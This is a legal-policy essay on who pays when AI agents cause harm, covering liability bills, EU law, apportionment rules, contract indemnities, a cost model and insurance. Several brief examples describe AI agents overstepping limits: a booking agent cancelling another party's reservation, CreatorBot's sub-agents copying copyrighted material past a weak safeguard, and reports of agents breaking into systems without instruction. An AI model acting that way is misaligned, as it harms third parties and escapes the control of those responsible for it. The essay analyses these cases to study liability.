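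Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, has proposed the RISE Act of 2025 to protect AI developers. If a doctor, lawyer or other "learned professional" used an AI product in their work and it made an error, the client could generally sue the professional but not the developer. In return, the developer would have to publish information about how the product works. According to the text on Congress.wiki, the protection would not cover fraud or knowing misrepresentation, and NBC News reports that it would not cover recklessness either.

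| Proposal | Who pays | On what test |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and deployers who modify or misuse the system or stand in for an absent developer | Carelessness, a broken promise, or a dangerous defect regardless of care |
| CLAIM draft | Developers | Harm caused by their agents, even if they took reasonable care |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Developers of the most advanced models, and possibly others in the chain | The state's product liability law |
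| RISE Act | Professionals who use the product | The professional's usual duty of care, with exceptions for developer misconduct |

The best argument for making developers pay for harm even when they were careful is that victims would no longer have to find a careless decision inside the company, which is the problem of proof that Cheong and colleagues raise. Developers would also have a reason to look for dangers that no court or regulator has thought of, and they could spread the cost over all their customers.

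The best argument for protecting developers is that they do not see how their products are used, while a doctor can examine the patient, check the AI's suggestion and refuse to follow it, and already has insurance against mistakes. If a developer had to pay for every doctor's misuse, it might withdraw the product from medicine or charge so much that only large hospitals could afford it. Lummis's proposal is reasonable where a trained person actually checks the work, but it makes little sense for an agent that acts before anyone can check.

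The wording of the AI LEAD Act also causes problems. A deployer is anyone who "uses or operates" an AI system, even for personal use, so an ordinary user could be held liable in place of a bankrupt developer. The definition of an AI system includes software that uses any "algorithmic or computational methods" to facilitate actions, so it might cover Railway's deletion system, which contained no AI. The bill is meant to cover harm to businesses, but it lists only individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys general as able to sue, so PocketOS might have to persuade an attorney general to act.

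Open-weight models are the hardest case for every proposal. Once developers have published the weights, they cannot recall the model, fix copies that others hold or see how people use them. If developers were liable for all later harm, a university that released a model for free could face claims larger than its budget. Such liability could end the publishing of open weights. Researchers would then lose models they can study freely, and small companies would depend on a few large suppliers.

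On the other side, makers who publish their model's weights choose to give up control, and they know that some users will remove the safeguards. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can at least cut off a customer who misuses it. If publishing the weights ended liability, the company that took the more dangerous course would have better legal protection.

The AI LEAD Act is probably stricter on open-weight developers than its sponsors intended. It excuses a developer from strict liability for harm caused solely by a substantial modification, but a change counts as substantial only if the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it. Developers widely anticipate that users will remove safeguards, so a court could hold that removing them is not a substantial modification, and the developer would lose the defence.

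The EU has a more sensible compromise. Its product liability directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but a business that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for the defects. Victims can then sue a company that earns money from the product and can test it before selling it. If a criminal downloads the model and runs it directly, victims have nobody to sue under the directive, although the criminal can still be held liable if the police find them.

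### The vendor and the model developer

The vendor in the invented case sold a badly designed product. The vendor could have had the party enter the polling date once, then inserted that date into every message automatically. This safeguard would have cost very little and would have worked even if the model had no information about elections. A warning that the assistant can make mistakes would not make up for the missing safeguard, because the 40,000 voters would never have seen the warning.

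The model developer has a much better defence. It supplied a general-purpose component with a well-known weakness that the vendor could have designed around. The defence would fail if the developer's engineers had helped design the texting assistant, or if the developer had known the model was unusually bad at dates and had kept this from its customers. The vendor's position would be even worse if the developer's usage rules forbade election messages and the vendor ignored them.

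The voters can rely on *Mobley* only to a limited extent. The party did use the vendor's product for a job campaign staff traditionally do, writing to voters. But no statute makes a campaign's agent liable for careless mistakes in the way that the discrimination statutes make an employer's agent liable for discrimination.

Product liability does not compensate the voters either, because nobody suffered injury or property damage. A court might also regard the wrong date as information rather than a product, like the advice in the mushroom book. The EU directive has the same limits. From December 2027, the AI Act would probably treat a similar assistant in Europe as high-risk, because it tries to influence how people vote. The vendor would then have to design it for human oversight, but voters could not claim damages under the Act.

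Under existing law, a court could agree that the assistant was defective and still award the voters nothing. The AI LEAD Act might change that. Its definition of harm includes "distortion of a person's behavior that would be highly offensive to a reasonable person". Voters who arrived at a closed polling station could argue that the text had distorted their behaviour and made them lose their vote. The vendor would reply that an honest mistake is not highly offensive, and it might win. If the voters won, the vendor would most likely pay, and the court would dismiss the claims against the party and the volunteer as long as the vendor was solvent and neither of them had modified or misused the assistant. The CLAIM Act also seems aimed at the vendor, since Trahan's press release refers to harm that developers cause through "their agents".

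## Dividing the loss among several principals

If a court held both the party and the vendor liable for the wrong polling date, it would still have to decide how much each must pay. If a new statute let each of the 40,000 voters claim $50, the total would be $2 million.

Under joint and several liability, the voters can collect the whole loss from either defendant. If the party pays everything and the court considers the two equally responsible, the party can then claim $1 million from the vendor as contribution. In England, the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 requires judges to set an amount that is just and equitable, given each defendant's responsibility for the damage. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share.

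Both rules lead to the same result if everyone can pay. If the vendor is bankrupt, the party must pay the vendor's share under joint and several liability, while under several liability the voters go without that money.

The standard objection to joint and several liability is that it can ruin a defendant who was barely at fault. In *Walt Disney World v. Wood* (1987), a woman was hurt on a Disney ride when her fiancé rammed her car. The jury put 85% of the fault on him, 14% on her and 1% on Disney. The Florida Supreme Court upheld a judgment that made Disney pay 86% of her damages. Florida has since largely abolished the rule, and other states have kept it in limited form. In Texas, for example, a defendant generally owes the whole loss only if it was more than 50% responsible.

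The objection matters for loosely affiliated principals because they often have a small share of the fault. Full joint and several liability would let the voters demand $2 million from the volunteer even if a jury found that person only 1% responsible for the texts.

The software itself should never be assigned a share of the loss. If a jury in a state with several liability could put 60% of the fault on the assistant, the voters would lose 60% of their damages, because nobody can collect money from a program. An employer answers for a human worker's share and can sometimes recover it from the worker. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), the House of Lords let an employer recover from a lorry driver what it had paid to a man he ran over. A deployer that pays for an AI agent's mistake can recover only from the other people and companies behind the agent.

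The European Union's new product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), imposes joint and several liability. A manufacturer's liability to the victim is not reduced when an outsider also helped cause the damage. A manufacturer that pays can seek recourse from the others, but it may agree in advance to waive that right against a small company that supplied faulty software. The vendor of a wrapper around a start-up's model could therefore end up paying for the model's defects. If everyone liable is insolvent, member states may compensate victims through special schemes, preferably without public money.

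### One worker, two employers

English courts used to assume that a worker lent by one firm to another had only one employer at a time, so in *Mersey Docks* only the harbour authority that had lent out the crane driver was liable for the harm he did. The Court of Appeal dropped the assumption in *Viasystems v Thermal Transfer* (2005). One firm had supplied a fitter's mate to another, and workers from both were supervising him when he crawled through some ducting, broke a sprinkler and flooded a factory. The court held both firms vicariously liable because both had the right to stop him, and it made each pay half.

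The American Restatement puts liability on whichever employer was in the better position to prevent the injury, and accepts that sometimes both were.

An AI agent, like a worker, can serve two principals. For example, a hotel and a tour company might share a booking agent. The tour company asks for ten rooms, and the agent finds them by cancelling a wedding party's reservation. If each company could have required approval for cancellations, a court that treated the agent like a worker should hold both liable. If only the hotel could change the rules on cancellations, the hotel is the better candidate for liability, though the tour company would still be liable for a careless request.

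The vendor of a wrapper resembles the harbour authority because it keeps control over how the agent works, while the deployer tells the agent what to do. *Viasystems* therefore supports making the vendor liable alongside the deployer. The argument is stronger for software than for a crane driver because a crane driver works for one hirer at a time, while a vendor can lend the same agent to a thousand deployers at once. Only the vendor is in a position to notice that the agent is making the same mistake for all of them.

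### What the contracts do with the risk

Companies can rearrange these shares among themselves with an indemnity, a promise to cover somebody else's liability. Model developers' standard terms shift much of the risk to the customer.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make users of its agentic features "responsible for actions they take" on the users' behalf. Users must also set appropriate limits and review what the agents do. OpenAI promises to cover business customers sued over model output that infringes intellectual property, but not if the customer ignored safety features or combined the output with another company's product. The exception for combined products could apply to many wrappers. Because the promise concerns intellectual property, it would not help with a claim over a wrong polling date.

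The May 2025 version of OpenAI's main agreement with business customers was more one-sided than it looked. It capped each side's liability at what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months, but the cap did not apply to indemnities. Customers had to indemnify OpenAI against third-party claims related to the applications they built, while OpenAI's indemnity covered only intellectual property claims.

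Suppose a vendor pays $60,000 a year for a model on such terms. If the voters recovered $2 million from the model developer, the developer could ask the vendor for all of it, though many American courts would require clearer wording before making the vendor pay for the developer's own carelessness. If the voters instead recovered the money from the vendor, the vendor could claim at most $60,000 from the developer under the contract, unless the developer had been grossly negligent or had acted wilfully.

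The current version of the agreement took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. Its automated summary, *OpenAI Business Terms*, still lists the twelve-month cap. ConductAtlas' *Limitation of Liability Cap* reports the same cap in Anthropic's commercial terms and describes such clauses as common. ConductAtlas also says that Anthropic's customers take on third-party claims arising from their data or their breaches of Anthropic's policies.

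These contract terms do not bind the voters, because a contract cannot take away the rights of someone who never agreed to it. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, for example, are an agreement between Anthropic and its customer. The terms determine only which company ultimately bears the cost, and only if the company that gave the indemnity can still pay. For defective products, the EU directive expressly forbids contract terms that limit what a company owes the injured person. A customer who is also the victim, such as a user whose agent wastes the user's own money, is bound by the terms unless consumer law overrides them.

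The terms could even help the voters against the vendor. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement made customers responsible for judging whether the output was accurate enough for their purpose, so a vendor on such terms could hardly argue that nobody had told it to check.

### Who has a reason to prevent the mistake

How a court divides the loss also affects whether anyone prevents it. Dalley would make whoever gains from an agent bear its foreseeable costs, but when two parties gain, each may leave the precautions to the other.

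The figures in this example are invented. Without precautions, there is a 1% chance of the $2 million loss. The expected loss is the loss multiplied by its probability, which is $20,000 here. The vendor can add a filter that checks dates, and the party can have someone supervise the assistant.

| Precautions | Their cost | Chance of the loss | Expected loss | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
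| None | $0 | 1% | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Vendor's filter | $3,000 | 0.4% | $8,000 | $11,000 |
| Party's supervision | $5,000 | 0.6% | $12,000 | $17,000 |
| Both | $8,000 | 0.2% | $4,000 | $12,000 |

The filter alone is the cheapest choice. Adding supervision would prevent another $4,000 of expected loss but cost $5,000.

Let *s* be the vendor's share of liability, and assume that both parties pay their shares whenever the loss occurs, however careful they were. If the other party does nothing, the filter reduces the expected loss from $20,000 to $8,000, which saves the vendor $12,000 × *s*. The vendor adds the filter if this saving exceeds the filter's $3,000 cost, which happens when *s* is greater than 25%.

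If the party is already supervising, the filter reduces the expected loss only from $12,000 to $4,000. The vendor then adds the filter if 8,000*s* is greater than 3,000, that is, if its share is above 37.5%.

Between these two figures, the result depends on what each side expects of the other. If the vendor bears 30% of the loss and expects no supervision, it adds the filter, and the party then has no reason to supervise. If the vendor expects supervision, it leaves the filter out. The party, which bears the other 70%, then supervises, because supervision costs it $5,000 and reduces its share of the loss by $5,600. Neither can do better by changing only its own decision, yet the total cost is $17,000 instead of $11,000. A vendor's share above 37.5% prevents this more expensive outcome, because the vendor then adds the filter whatever the party does.

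An equal split would therefore work if the vendor could pay its share. But suppose the vendor has only $400,000. If the loss occurs, it owes $1 million but can lose only the $400,000. The filter lowers the chance of losing that money by 0.6 percentage points, which is worth $2,400 to the vendor. The filter costs $3,000, so the vendor does not add it. Economists call a defendant that cannot pay all it owes "judgment-proof".

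Under several liability, the party still owes only $1 million, and the voters lose the $600,000 that the vendor cannot pay. Supervision would cost the party $5,000 and save it only $4,000, so the party does nothing either, which leads to the highest cost in the table.

Under joint and several liability, the party has to cover the shortfall, so it stands to lose $1.6 million. The filter is now worth $9,600 to the party, which can refuse to sign the contract without it or pay the $3,000 itself. Supervision would save the party only $6,400 and cost $5,000, so demanding the filter makes more financial sense.

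This solution needs someone who can bargain with the vendor and check that the filter works, for instance by trying to send a test message with a wrong date. A volunteer who uses whatever the party supplies can't do either, which is a good reason not to make volunteers cover anyone else's share.

The model assumes more precise probabilities than anyone has, and it ignores legal costs, damage to reputation and anything the AI model's developer could do. It also ignores that the vendor could spread the cost of one filter over every campaign it serves. Under ordinary negligence law the shares would not be fixed in advance, and a vendor that had taken reasonable care would owe nothing, which gives it a further reason to add the filter. The most doubtful assumption is the $2 million, because if courts award nothing for a lost vote, neither company avoids any damages by being careful.

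### Tracing fault through a graph

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes a method for tracing and apportioning fault when people cause harm through AI agents. The method would use an agent's observable features as evidence about the people who shaped it, and would never hold the agent itself liable. The goal the agent was built to pursue is evidence of their purpose, the risks it could predict are evidence of what they could have foreseen, and its safeguards are evidence of how careful they were.

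The court then draws a graph, with a point for each person, company and AI agent and an arrow for each influence of one on another. It gives every arrow a label, such as "control" or "design choice", and uses the three kinds of evidence to assign a weight, such as heavy, moderate or light.

In Mukherjee and Chang's main example, a user asks an agent, CreatorBot, for a report on market trends. CreatorBot starts sub-agents called ScraperBots, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Mukherjee and Chang suppose that the developer had rewarded CreatorBot for collecting data quickly, that its logs contained warnings of probable infringement, and that its only safeguard was an easily bypassed list of banned sites. The developer's arrow is therefore heavy. The user's arrow is light, especially if the product never showed that sub-agents were running, but it would be heavy if the user had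 told CreatorBot to bypass a competitor's access restrictions.

Mukherjee and Chang also apply the method to a real accident. In October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi's software mistook its own collision with her for a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. The robotaxi had no driver to blame, so the graph focuses on Cruise's design, which they compare with Waymo's published protocol of braking to a full stop.

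The method is a good way to organise evidence, particularly about sub-agents. A court can follow the arrow back from the ScraperBots to CreatorBot, and then to whoever let CreatorBot start them, so the inquiry doesn't end with a program that nobody can sue.

It is much less useful for dividing the loss. Mukherjee and Chang accept that the weights are a matter of judgment for the judge or jury, and they leave causation and damages to other rules. Two heavy arrows could mean an equal split or 80% and 20%. They even allow that a malicious user's instruction could count as a superseding cause, which would normally relieve the developer of liability altogether. In the filter example, the difference between a 30% share and a 40% share can decide whether the vendor takes the precaution, and "heavy" and "moderate" are too vague to distinguish those shares. They suggest that a court could use numbers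 instead, but the numbers would come from the same judgment.

They also go too far in proposing to treat a developer as knowing the risks reflected in the model's training data. A large language model's training data describes nearly every danger that people have written about, so hardly anything would count as unforeseeable. Specific warnings in an agent's logs are better evidence of foresight. Relying on them could tempt companies to record fewer warnings, unless courts also hold missing records against the company, as Yao proposes.

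### Insurers and AI agents in 2026

Insurance could solve the problem of the vendor with $400,000, because the insurer would pay the victims and could charge less to a vendor with a filter. But many insurers are trying to limit what they cover.

For a long time, ordinary business insurance policies did not mention AI, so they covered many AI losses by default. Lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). Some of that cover remains. For example, a cyber or property policy may pay for lost business when an AI logistics platform fails (Jones Day, 2026, *AEye on Coverage Maximizing Insurance for AI Risks Amid Emerging Exclusions*).

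In January 2026 Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office drafts standard American policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest, form CG 40 47, removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes libel) "arising out of" generative AI. According to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the definition covers any trained system that can create content such as text or code, which would include nearly every AI agent built on a language model.

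The insurer Berkley went further with an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that the exclusion extends to an insured company's failure to identify content that someone else made with AI.

In July, Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the standard exclusions, did not know how many insurers had adopted them. Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that by November the exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most policyholders had not checked their cover. As of July, no leading court decision had addressed how to read them. The phrase "arising out of" could cause many disputes, for instance when an employee adds a mistake while editing text drafted by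 an AI agent.

Insurers have sound reasons to be cautious. Lyons points out that one badly adjusted AI camera on a production line could approve a whole faulty batch and lead to thousands of identical claims at once. Li writes in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that AI agents often leave sparse records and do not behave the same way every time, which makes their risks hard to price. Li imagines an agent that misreads a shared inbox and sends a binding settlement offer to the wrong person. Lam told Insurance Journal that without exclusions, underwriters might refuse to insure some businesses at all.

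*As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026) reports that MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing the wording of their cyber policies after the intrusions of summer 2026. One question is whether an AI agent that breaks in without a human's instruction counts as an attacker under policies written with human hackers in mind.

Other companies sell the missing cover. Rooprai and Saini report that Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL insure against specific AI risks, including false outputs. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, raised $10 million to monitor its customers' AI agents, block bad actions and cover the remaining risk with its own money. This arrangement is promising because the company that pays for a mistake can also prevent it. But $10 million would not cover much if one faulty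 model update affected many customers on the same day.

The vendor with $400,000 would probably not buy insurance voluntarily. Its expected loss without a filter or insurance is $4,000. Insuring its full $1 million share would cost at least $10,000 without the filter, or $7,000 with it ($4,000 for the insurance and $3,000 for the filter). The party would have to insist on insurance in the contract, or a legislature would have to require it, as legislatures do for car owners.

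### The bill for the wrong date

If the vendor had only $400,000, the party should have to cover the rest of the vendor's share, because it chose the vendor and could have asked about its filter and insurance. The volunteer, if liable at all, should owe only their own share.

The model developer is a harder case, because it is probably the richest company in the chain. If a jury found it 5% responsible, full joint and several liability would let the voters collect the whole $2 million from it. It could recover at most $400,000 of that through its indemnity from the vendor. That would be harsh on a company that had sold an ordinary component, and a threshold like the one in Texas would prevent it. The candidate was not careless and would owe nothing.

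The party's general liability insurance would probably not pay, even without an AI exclusion, because those policies don't cover the loss of a vote. The vendor's professional liability policy is more likely to cover the mistake, unless it has an exclusion like Berkley's.
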